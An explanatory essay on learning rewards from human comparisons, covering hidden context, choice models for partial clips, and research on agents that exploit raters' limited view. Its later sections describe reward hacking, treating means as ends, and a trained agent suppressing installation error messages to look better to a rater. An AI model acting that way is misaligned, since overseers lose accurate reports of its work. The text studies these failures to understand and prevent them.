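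The Jeffrey-Bolker view has costs too. It treats actions as propositions, so people have to assign probabilities to their own choices, which some philosophers think makes no sense. More seriously for reward learning, preferences no longer determine beliefs. Bolker's equations, which Joyce reproduces, turn one combination of beliefs and values into others that fit exactly the same preferences. Here they are applied to the clinic:

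| Proposition | Trusting rater's probability | Trusting rater's value | Doubtful rater's probability | Doubtful rater's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 47.5% | 10 | 16.1% | 10 |
| Everyone struck off | 2.5% | −20 | 16.1% | 3.7 |
| List halved | 50% | 5 | 67.8% | 5 |
| "Cleared" | 50% | 8.5 | 32.2% | 6.8 |

The trusting rater is horrified by striking patients off but thinks it very unlikely to be how the list gets cleared. The doubtful rater thinks it as likely as treatment but barely minds it. They rank all four propositions in the same order, and would also agree about combinations such as "halved or struck off". But if treatment is only 50% likely, clearing the list is a disaster by the trusting rater's values and an improvement by the doubtful rater's. We can't tell from rankings which kind of rater we have, however many descriptions they rank.

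Joyce doesn't think this is a flaw in Jeffrey's theory. A Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think some events likelier than others, so we shouldn't expect preferences to reveal everything a person believes. Joyce adds separate conditions on how a person ranks propositions by confidence. Together with the conditions on preferences, these determine the probabilities uniquely and the utilities up to the choice of zero and unit.

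This suggests asking raters how likely they think treatment is, as well as which description they prefer. The trusting rater would say treatment is far likelier than striking off, and the doubtful rater would say they are equally likely. A lottery with stated odds would also distinguish them. If the raters had to choose between halving the list for certain and a coin toss that decides whether everyone is treated or everyone is struck off, the trusting rater would halve the list and the doubtful rater would take the toss.

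### When some raters know more than the reward model

So far we have considered one rater, who averages over the detailed states and then chooses. A reward model fitted to many such choices recovers the differences between the averages, if the raters share the same beliefs and values and the Bradley-Terry rule is right. Often, though, raters know things that aren't in the training data. A nurse might know what happened at one particular clinic, while the data contain only the two sentences and the nurse's choice.

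In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they were following. Their opening example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on everyone's choices therefore learns to score answers higher when they leave the grant out. Leaving it out is slightly more convenient for most users but very harmful to the few who need the money.

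Suppose option A is better than option B by 1 in 90% of contexts, and B is better by 20 in the other 10%. On average, B is better by 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. A rater who doesn't know the context, and so averages over contexts before choosing, will prefer B with probability σ(1.1), or about 75%.

Raters who know the context answer for that context. They choose A with probability σ(1), about 73%, in the common contexts and almost never in the rare ones. The pooled share for A is 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0, or about 66%, so a reward model trained on the pooled answers will score A higher, even though these raters knew more than the one who averaged. More reliable raters would make this worse. If they never made mistakes, as Siththaranjan and colleagues assume, A would get 90% of the votes.

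This is because a vote doesn't show how strong the rater's preference is. In the rare contexts, B gets hardly more votes with an advantage of 20 than it would with an advantage of 5.

The same thing can happen at the clinic. Suppose that 60% of cleared lists result from treatment, and that raters know what happened in their own cases. Raters then choose "cleared" over "halved" about 60% of the time, but the average value of "cleared" is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, 7 less than that of "halved".

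Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general result about the pooled scores. They assume unlimited data, pairs picked uniformly at random, and a model that can give any score to any option. The scores then rank the options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats another one. Jean-Charles de Borda introduced the count as a voting rule in the 18th century. To see why the result holds, recall that training on one pair stops when the predicted share of votes equals the actual share. With many options, and no penalty on the size of the scores, training stops when this is true of each option's total across all its comparisons:

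Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a preferred to c), summed over every other option c

An option's predicted total rises with its score, so an option that wins more of its comparisons must end up with a higher score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking agrees with the ranking by average value if the hidden context adds independent random variation with the same distribution to every option, except for some unusual distributions. In the clinic the two rankings disagree, because "halved" is always worth 5 while "cleared" may be worth 10 or −20. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by averages from comparisons alone. The A and B case shows why, assuming raters make no mistakes. A gets 90% of the votes whether B is better by 20 in the rare contexts or by only 2, but B is better on average by 1.1 in the first case and A is better by 0.7 in the second. Numerical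 ratings don't have this problem, since a least-squares fit to each option's true value in each context recovers the average, but people would have to use the rating scale in the same way.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that adding similar options can also change the winner of a Borda count. Suppose we add "The list is down by 45%" to the clinic's two descriptions, and raters make no mistakes. In the 60% of cases where the clinic treated everyone, they rank "cleared" first, "halved" second and the new option last. In the other 40%, they rank "halved" first and "cleared" last. Before the addition, "cleared" won with 0.6 of the votes against 0.4. Now its vote shares against the other two options add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while those of "halved" add up to 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. "Halved" therefore wins, which happens to be the right answer here, although nothing about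 the clinic has changed.

There is also a case for the rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. When the hidden context is the rater's identity, this stops a few people with extreme preferences from deciding everything, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous. The rule is harder to defend when the hidden context is a fact about the outcome. Raters who vote against "cleared" because they know that the clinic abandoned its patients have information the others lack, and the others would agree with them if they had it.

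*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which the contexts are questions put to a language model. One answering strategy has the highest total utility across the questions but ranks first on none of them. It gets 3 Borda points and loses to a strategy with lower total utility, which gets 4.

### Detecting hidden context

Since comparisons alone can't always recover the averages, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning to detect when hidden context matters. The reward model gives each option a distribution of scores instead of a single score. One version learns a mean and a standard deviation for each option and is trained with Thurstone's formula. The other learns probabilities for a fixed set of scores, so the distribution can have any shape.

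A wide distribution suggests that something the model can't see is affecting the answers. For a whole dataset, the method gives a figure called r²:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within each option)

An r² near 1 means the visible features account for almost all the variation in scores. Thurstone scores have no fixed scale, but this doesn't affect r², because rescaling multiplies both variances by the same factor.

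Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data, in which the options were numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number. An option of 0.8 or more was worth either double its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss, so its average value was still its own number. Ordinary preference learning followed the Borda count, which scores an option at 0.7 above a better one at 0.9 because the first wins 80% of its comparisons and the second only half. The distributional method correctly gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

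They then used a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot responses and others the more harmless one. The reward model's input didn't include which instruction applied. The version with means and standard deviations had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 on the two combined. For the other version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. So r² fell when hidden context was present, but no fixed level of r² indicates hidden context, since 0.53 was one version's figure for the combined data and the other's for the harmlessness data alone.

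The researchers also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They measured how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one:

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
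| Ordinary, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (fixed scores), combined data, by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional (fixed scores), combined data, by lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the last row, the researchers scored each answer by the value that only 1% of its distribution falls below. This penalises answers that raters disagree about. It roughly halved the ordinary model's jailbreak rate and lowered accuracy by two points. The models and prompts date from 2023, and the test covered only how reward models score pairs of answers, not how a chatbot trained on those scores would behave.

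The improvement came entirely from caution. Judged by average scores alone, the distributional models ranked harmful answers higher slightly more often than the ordinary model did. We should expect this from the A and B case. If a model with means and standard deviations predicts that A gets 66% of the votes, it must give A the higher mean, whatever the standard deviations are. The method can show that A and B need a closer look, but not that B is better on average.

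The method can also detect a detail only if it affects some raters' answers. If all the raters read "The waiting list is cleared", know nothing more and are 95% sure that the people on it were treated, their answers will differ only by ordinary noise.

Later researchers have mostly tried to model the context. *AllotNet* (2026), which studies judgements about allocating humanitarian aid, lists several such designs, including mixtures of reward models and models that infer an unobserved context. Its own model learns several sets of values and uses recorded facts to weight them. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (2026) predicts a distribution of preferences from the recorded context. In tests where the true preferences were known, it reproduced the distribution of choices in new contexts more accurately than the four methods it was compared with. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal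 Lottery* (2025) proposes replacing the Borda count with a voting rule that picks an option at random, using probabilities that no other mixture of options can beat in majority votes.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives an upper bound on the error in estimated Borda counts. The bound keeps shrinking as more people take part, but beyond a certain point extra answers from the same people no longer reduce it. Even a perfect estimate of the Borda count would put A above B. To correct that ranking, engineers need to record what the raters knew, or ask them how much better one option is than the other.

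## Descriptions that stop before the outcome is complete

A description can leave out the future as well as details of the present. A two-second clip may end with a robot in mid-stride, and a clinic's quarterly report covers nothing after the quarter ends. Many different courses of events could begin with the same clip or report, so we can treat it as a description that is coarse in time. To judge it, a rater has to guess what happens next. Engineers then have to decide how to account for that guess when they fit a reward model, because the usual method doesn't.

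### Three models of the choice

Suppose a rater compares two reports on the same clinic over the same quarter. In the first, the clinic trained two nurses and treated hardly anyone. In the second, it treated more patients and trained nobody. The total reward during the quarter is −1 in the first report and 1 in the second. The highest total reward the clinic can get afterwards is 9 with the trained nurses and 4 without them.

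Each of the three models gives a report a score, then puts the difference between two scores into the logistic formula of Bradley and Terry. Partial return is the sum of the rewards shown, where sₜ is the state at step t and aₜ is the action:

partial return = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Christiano and colleagues assumed this model, and most later work has kept it. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, based on how far the behaviour falls short of the best available:

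regret = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V\*(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it acts as well as possible. Q\*(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The regret of an action is V\*(s) minus Q\*(s, a), and the regret of a clip is the sum over its actions. The rater tends to choose the clip with less regret. If the result of each action is certain, a clip's regret equals V\* at its start, minus the rewards shown, minus V\* at its end.

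Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose the bootstrapped return, which adds the rewards shown to the return that the rater expects from the last state, s_T:

bootstrapped return = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

Here V is the rater's own estimate, which may be wrong. If the rater correctly expects 9 and 4, the models give these results:

| Choice model | Score for "trained nurses" | Score for "treated patients" | Predicted share choosing "trained nurses" |
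|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | 1 | 12% |
| Regret, with its sign reversed | 0 | −3 | 95% |
| Bootstrapped return | −1 + 9 = 8 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 95% |

Regret and bootstrapped return agree here because both reports start from the same state, nothing happens by chance, and the rater's expectations are right. They can differ when luck affects the outcome. For example, someone who buys a winning lottery ticket has a high bootstrapped return but also positive regret, because buying the ticket was still a poor decision. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the rater imagines the agent continuing under its current policy. This requires less knowledge than imagining the best possible behaviour.

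### Which model predicts people better

Knox and colleagues give an example in which partial return seems plainly wrong. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends before the crash. Another shows a car scraping the wall as it escapes. The first car has lost nothing yet, so its clip has the higher partial return, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

To test the models, the researchers taught people to drive a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. People then compared pairs of short paths. After removing those who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The cross-entropy loss on held-out answers was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for guessing. This means the partial return model typically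 gave the recorded answer a probability of roughly 54%, and the regret model roughly 57%. Regret was the better predictor, but neither model predicted people well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the path that left the van better placed.

With small datasets of about 18 to 90 preferences, reward models fitted with regret also led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted with partial return. With 181 or more preferences, both kinds always did. But the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to improve the results for partial return. Without those pairs, partial return led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

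Comparing clips of the same length can't reveal a constant added to the reward for every step, because the constant raises all their partial returns equally. The constant matters when a task can end early. A van that loses $1 per move should hurry to its destination. If we add $2 to every move, the van earns $1 per move and should drive around forever.

A separate test used 100 randomly generated delivery grids and no human raters. The researchers generated artificial preferences with each choice model, then fitted a reward model to them using the same choice model. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour in more grids at every dataset size, with and without random errors in the answers. This shows that regret-based answers would be more informative if people gave them, but it isn't evidence that people do.

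The human raters had learned the grid's rules and rewards, so they could predict fairly well what would follow each path. This probably favoured the regret model, though the researchers had designed the grid so that the best route was hard to see from most places.

The choice between the three has mattered less for language models, because raters usually compare complete answers, and the fitting treats each answer as a single step. The choice matters more when raters judge part of a longer task. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining where it will lead, and that their preference can reverse if they expect the reasoning to go badly.

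### Recovering goals from a rater with false beliefs

Suppose our rater wrongly expects the trained nurses to leave for another hospital, and so expects a return of 2 after the training instead of 9. The bootstrapped return for "trained nurses" is then −1 + 2 = 1, compared with 5 for "treated patients", so the rater picks "treated patients" 98% of the time. An engineer who assumes the rater's choices reflect regret, and whose world model correctly predicts that the nurses will stay, would wrongly conclude that the rater dislikes training for its own sake.

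Marklund and Van Roy avoid this by fitting a reward function r and a value function V together. A clip's score is the sum of the rewards of the states it passes through, plus the value of the state where it stops, so comparisons of enough different clips can separate r from V. The rater's mistake about the nurses ends up in V. The agent then discards V and plans with r and its own world model, so the mistake doesn't affect its plans.

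Their Alignment Theorem gives two conditions under which this works:

- Some reward function on states and actions expresses the rater's preferences between complete, endless futures, including gambles over them.
- The rater chooses between clips as if picturing one fixed way for the agent to act and the world to respond after a clip ends, and then preferring the clip with the better pictured future.

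The rater's picture of what happens after a clip can be badly wrong, but the effects of each clip must eventually fade in it, so that the long-run share of time spent in each state doesn't depend on where the clip stopped. A rater who thinks one clip ends with the clinic closing for good would violate this condition, though Marklund and Van Roy can handle some violations by adding fictitious states. If the conditions hold, some pair of r and V reproduces all the rater's choices between clips, and in any such pair, r ranks endless futures correctly.

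The proof relies on the long-run average reward the rater expects. Because the effects of the clip fade, this average is the same wherever the clip stops. The rater's choices reveal each step's reward minus this average. False beliefs change the average, but subtracting the same constant from every step of an endless future doesn't change which future is better.

In practice the method needs a lot of data. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two raters who both wanted a robot to reach one corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One falsely believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The method recovered the same goal from both, but even on this small grid it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger values of V slowed learning further.

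Comparing only clips that end in the same state speeds up learning because V then cancels. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used a similar design for its simulated raters, whose trajectories all began and ended in the same state. Engineers could also simulate the rest of each clip and show it to the rater.

The bootstrapped model is a fairly safe choice when engineers don't know how raters think. If raters ignore the future, the fit can set V to zero and lose nothing. But if raters judge by regret and have false beliefs about how the world works, none of the three models recovers their goals.

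The theorem also assumes that the rater sees the states in the clip. It allows for false beliefs about what will happen after the clip, but not about what happened in it. When a rater reads "The clinic's waiting list is cleared", the clinic has already either treated the patients or removed them from the list. If the rater assumes the wrong one, the mistake would distort the fitted reward. Marklund and Van Roy leave this problem to later work.

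### When a means becomes an end

If raters look ahead but engineers still fit a partial return model, the reward model will score a state partly for what raters expect to follow from it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes a related criticism of inferring rewards from people's behaviour, and argues that an AI system needs to learn why a person values an outcome as well as how much.

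Rewarding an agent for useful steps towards a goal can be disastrous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with an example that has only three states, which we can picture as the work of a transplant team. The team waits for a donor organ (reward 0), prepares a patient (−1), and carries out the transplant (100), then goes back to waiting. An organ arrives on only 1% of the time steps spent waiting, and the team can keep a patient in preparation for as long as it likes.

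The best policy is to always move on. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the reward model gives preparation a score of 5 instead of −1, because raters were pleased to see a transplant coming. By that score, moving on earns (5 + 100)/102, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in preparation earns 5 per step. The agent therefore keeps the patient in preparation forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

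A much smaller error is enough. If the other two rewards are correct, staying pays better as soon as preparation scores more than 0.99, which is an error of about 2 when a transplant is worth 100. Marklund and colleagues measure this kind of error by a degree of conflation, β:

fitted reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Value here means the return expected from a state under the best policy, relative to the average. For the transplant team, a β of just over 2% is enough. The proof shows that any β above zero leads to the worst result if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. This happens whenever the chance of leaving the waiting state is below β/3 and the reward for the goal is above 9/β². For a β of 1%, that means a chance below 1 in 300 and a reward above 90,000. The transplant figures show that these bounds are stricter than necessary.

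Ordinary fitting can produce a far larger β. Suppose raters compare one-step clips that start in the same state, and choose by bootstrapped return with correct expectations. The reward for the starting state cancels, so their choices depend only on the values of the states where the clips end. Given unlimited comparisons that connect all the states, a partial-return fit assigns each state a reward equal to its value plus a constant, which is a β of 100%. The transplant agent then stays in preparation whenever a transplant is worth more than about 1.01. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

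This is consistent with the earlier result that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. With γ = 1, the added term is positive when the agent moves towards a goal, negative by the same amount when it moves back, and zero when it stays still. The faulty reward model instead rewards the agent again at every step it spends in the useful state.

Something similar happened when Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. The reward model gave points for reaching the top rung, and the trained agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment starts by asking patients to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then for longer periods. If the reward model rewards each short success, the therapist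 may get more reward by repeating the first exercise than by curing the patient.

Their proof covers only the three-state example, and they say real reward models are unlikely to mix reward and value so neatly. They expect problems when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and an agent can easily stay in states that are useful but unrewarding.

### Changing the raters instead

Another approach is to keep the choice model and get raters to follow it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried this with the delivery grid in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed some raters each path's partial return or regret. They trained others to calculate one of these numbers, with practice questions and feedback, and tested some of them in a new game set in space. For another group they changed only the question, asking "Which path has better immediate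 outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?"

The table gives the share of answers that each target model predicted correctly when the researchers assumed no random errors:

| Intervention | Target model | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the number | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
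| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing raters the numbers had large effects, but engineers must already know the true reward to do this, so the method can't be used to discover one. Training raters worked nearly as well for partial return. It added less for regret, perhaps because untrained raters already followed regret fairly closely. It added nothing in the new game, where raters found it harder to concentrate. Changing the question had a clear effect only for partial return. In a version of the grid with random tunnels, a question meant to encourage one choice model significantly shifted answers towards another.

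The groups were small, with about 40 people each for showing the numbers and only 9 or 10 for the other interventions. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 people from the main training experiment and 33 of 60 from the first question experiment, mostly for failing checks of attention or understanding. Influenced answers usually led to better reward models. The main exception was training for partial return in the original grid, which led to worse reward models even though the answers fitted the partial-return model better.

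Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how raters express their values, not the values themselves. In the experiment, they could check the results against the true reward because they had told the raters what everything in the grid was worth. In ordinary use, nobody has that reward to check against, so better agreement with a choice model would show that raters had learned the rule, but not that the rule captures what they care about.

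Raters trained for partial return were also told to set aside their own judgement and not choose a path just because the van looked likely to do better later. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, they averaged 4.2 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 6.3 for raters trained for regret.

At the clinic, a rater trained this way would have to prefer the quarter with extra treatments, even if they could see that the clinic was about to run short of nurses. This does no harm if the agent's world model predicts the shortage, but if it doesn't, the rater's training has removed their warning about the shortage from the data.

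## What an agent does with details the rater cannot see

A rater who reads "The clinic's waiting list is cleared" may be wrong about what has already happened as well as what will happen next. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Leon Lang, Davis Foote and colleagues analysed how such mistakes affect training. In their theory, the agent sees every detailed state, the rater sees only descriptions, and the training method treats the rater's answers as if the rater had seen everything.

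### How good events look

The theory starts with a belief matrix, B. It has a row for each description and a column for each detailed course of events, and each row gives the rater's probabilities for what lies behind that description. For the clinic rater who is 95% sure of treatment, the matrix is:

| Description | Everyone treated | Everyone struck off | List halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The clinic's waiting list is cleared" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
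| "The list is halved" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If G is the column of true returns (10, −20 and 5), multiplying B by G gives 8.5 and 5, the same averages that Jeffrey's formula gives. The rater compares these averages, which replace the true returns in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Standard training assumes that the rater compared true returns instead. It therefore gives each course of events the value that the rater gave to its description. If a course of events s always produces the same description, d(s), then unlimited answers lead to the following return function, apart from a constant:

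G_obs(s) = (BG)(d(s))

This is the apparent return. Treating everyone and striking everyone off both have an apparent return of 8.5. The agent then looks for the policy that maximizes expected apparent return, J_obs, when it should maximize expected true return, J. Lang and colleagues show that the same happens with methods that skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices.

Suppose that a plan to treat the patients has an 80% chance of reaching everyone and a 20% chance of reaching only half, while striking people off always works:

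| Plan | Expected true return | Expected apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the patients | 9 | 7.8 |
| Strike everyone off | −20 | 8.5 |

The agent strikes everyone off. The rater's 95% may have been accurate for the clinics they had known, but training has changed how this clinic clears its list, and the rater still believes the old figure. Collecting new answers during training largely stopped the Atari agents from exploiting their reward models, but it wouldn't help here, because raters would still see the same sentence. Lang and colleagues prove that apparent and true returns would agree on average if the rater knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, though they consider this case unrealistic. Such a rater would know that this agent strikes patients off, and would value "cleared" at −20.

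Changing how the rater answers wouldn't fix the standard method either. Suppose "halved" scores 5 and "cleared" scores x. Treating the patients then scores 0.8x + 0.2 × 5, which always lies between x and 5. If x is above 5, striking everyone off scores higher, and if x is below 5, halving the list on purpose does. Lang and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that sometimes no pattern of answers leads to the best policy.

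### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The rater can err in either direction, so the theory uses two measures of error for each course of events:

overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Striking everyone off has an overestimation error of 28.5. Successful treatment has an underestimation error of 1.5, because the rater suspects that the clinic may have struck people off. Lang and colleagues average these errors over everything a policy might lead to, and define two failures relative to a reference policy, which is usually the best one:

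- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher expected apparent return.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower expected true return.

For deception in this sense, it is enough that training favours policies that give the rater false beliefs, even if the agent has no intention to deceive. The researchers illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest planning what to do next. Spending the whole hour on the report would leave the adviser better informed, but would waste the 45 minutes they could have spent planning.

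Their main theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. Under this assumption, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any truly best policy that doesn't look best.

The proof is short. For any course of events, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, so for any policy the average overestimation minus the average underestimation equals J_obs − J. Now compare the two policies. The rise in overestimation plus the fall in underestimation must equal the gain in apparent return plus the loss in true return. At the clinic, that is

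28.5 + 1.2 = 0.7 + 29

The right-hand side is positive because the chosen policy looks better but is worse. At least one term on the left must therefore be positive, and each term corresponds to one of the failures. Striking everyone off counts as both failures, but it doesn't seem to justify anything, so the definition of overjustification covers some behaviour that doesn't fit the name.

In a clearer case, treatment always reaches everyone, and the clinic can also send the rater a record of each treatment, which uses staff time worth 1. Treating patients without sending records is worth 10 but looks like 8.5 to the rater. Treating them and sending records is worth 9 and looks like 9, so the agent sends records. This is 1 worse than the best policy. But if the clinic couldn't send records, treating patients and striking them off would both look like 8.5, and the agent would have no reason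 to prefer treatment. So a policy can count as overjustification and still be the best that engineers could get from this rater with standard training.

### Hiding an error message

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs software while the rater reads a log. The agent first installs drivers for a graphics card, for a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If the installation then fails, the reward drops by a further r, because the rater would also object to the concealment.

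Let h be the rater's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers.

| What happens after the drivers are in | What the log shows | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | Drivers only | 1 | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| CUDA fails openly | Drivers, then an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides it | Drivers only | −4 − r | 1 − h(5 + r) |
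| CUDA succeeds | Drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |

Hiding errors makes a difference only if the installation fails. It then looks better than an open failure when 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, or

h < 5/(5 + r)

If r is 1, the agent learns to hide errors unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a log without a CUDA message conceals a failure. If r is 5, the threshold falls to 50%. Raters who only mildly dislike concealment must therefore be very suspicious to prevent it.

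For example, with a 50% chance of success, r = 1 and h = 50%, an open attempt is worth 3.5 and looks like 3.5 to the rater. An attempt with hidden errors is worth 3 but looks like 4.5, so the agent hides its errors, which is deceptive inflation. When the researchers trained agents at this chance of success with various penalties and levels of suspicion, the behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted.

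More suspicion solves the problem only if CUDA is worth attempting, which requires a chance of success above one in three. Below that, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, but standard training never finds this policy if success is possible. An attempt with hidden errors ends either in the same log as stopping or in a visible success, so it always looks better to the rater than stopping. If suspicion is above the threshold, the agent makes an open attempt instead. With a 10% chance of success, this is worth −2.5, compared with 1 for stopping. The agent accepts the lower value to avoid leaving a log that the rater distrusts, which is overjustification.

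In a second example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only failures, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. A "verbose" setting also records successes, but it adds text that the rater would rather not read. Suppose the installation has a 50% chance of success and the extra text lowers the reward by 1. If the rater sees no log entry for NumPy and thinks a silent success is more than 30% likely, the agent does best by skipping NumPy. Below 30%, it uses the verbose setting. The best policy is to install NumPy with default logging, but the agent doesn't choose it at any level of trust, because to the rater it looks the same as skipping NumPy when the installation works and worse when it fails. The trained agents again behaved mostly as predicted, with four exceptions near the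 boundary between verbose logging and skipping NumPy.

### What engineers could recover if they knew the rater's beliefs

Part of the problem is that standard training uses the wrong model of the rater. If engineers knew B exactly and took it into account, unlimited answers from the rater would let them determine BG up to a constant. They would then have to recover G from BG.

This isn't always possible. Adding a function G′ to the true returns changes none of the rater's answers if BG′ = 0, which means that the changes cancel out on average under every description. The set of all such functions is the kernel of B, written ker B. The new returns must also be ones that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce. If Γ is the matrix that adds up state rewards into returns, the possible return functions make up its image, im Γ. Lang and colleagues prove that the answers determine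 the returns up to a constant and an element of

ker B ∩ im Γ

They call this set the ambiguity. At the clinic, each of the three courses of events can have its own reward, so Γ rules nothing out. Subtracting 2 from the return for treating everyone and adding 38 to the return for striking everyone off leaves the average for "cleared" unchanged, because 0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × 38 = 0. But treatment is now worth 8 and striking off is worth 18. A rater with these values would answer every question as ours does, but would want the clinic to strike everyone off. Knowing the rater's beliefs can even make the result worse. Lang and colleagues give a case in which standard training finds the best policy, but some return functions that fit the same answers lead to a bad one.

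The ambiguity can disappear when different sequences of events share states. In the NumPy example, only the log that mentions just Python is unclear. We can work out the return for skipping NumPy from the clear logs by adding the return for Python followed by a failed NumPy installation to the return for doing nothing, then subtracting the return for a failed NumPy installation without Python. If the rater thinks a silent success has a 10% chance and values the unclear log at 0.5 more than skipping NumPy, a silent success must be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5 more than skipping it. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The rater's answers determine only the average value of those two cases, so a reward model that fits the answers perfectly might still assign a much higher reward to suppressing errors.

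An unreliable description can be easier to work with than a vague one. Suppose the clinic's reports say either "treated" or "struck off" and are right two-thirds of the time, and that the rater thought both states equally likely beforehand. The rater values a report of "treated" at (2/3) × 10 + (1/3) × (−20) = 0, and one of "struck off" at −10. This gap of 10 is a third of the true gap, so engineers who know the error rate can multiply it by three to recover the true gap of 30. They can't do this with "cleared", which is always true but never distinguishes the two states.

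Lang and colleagues tested the idea on simulated raters, with a penalty of 1 for hidden failures or verbose logs. The belief in the table is the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure (CUDA) or a silent success (NumPy) when the log mentions neither. The figures in brackets are the true return lost compared with the best policy.

| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief | Standard training | Training that models the belief |
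|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% | Hides errors (0.5) | Hides errors (0.5) |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% | Attempts it openly (3.5) | Stops (0) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% | Skips NumPy (2) | Installs quietly (0) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% | Uses verbose logs (0.5) | Installs quietly (0) |

Modelling the belief led to the best policy in three of the four cases, and standard training did so in none. The researchers attribute the result in the second row to luck, since the CUDA task is ambiguous there too. The conditions were also as favourable as possible, because the method had the exact belief matrix and the rater's exact choice probabilities, and there were only 28 pairs of different trajectories to compare.

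With real raters, engineers could only estimate B. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes in B do limited damage if there is no ambiguity. If the assumed matrix differs from the true one by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, then

error in the inferred returns ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

Here ‖G‖ is the overall size of the true returns. Q depends only on B and Γ and can be very large when the rater's beliefs come close to leaving an ambiguity. In the NumPy example, if the rater puts 90% on a silent success and engineers assume 85%, they infer that NumPy is worth 5.3 instead of 5. If the rater puts 10% on it and engineers assume 5%, the same five-percentage-point error doubles the inferred value to 10.

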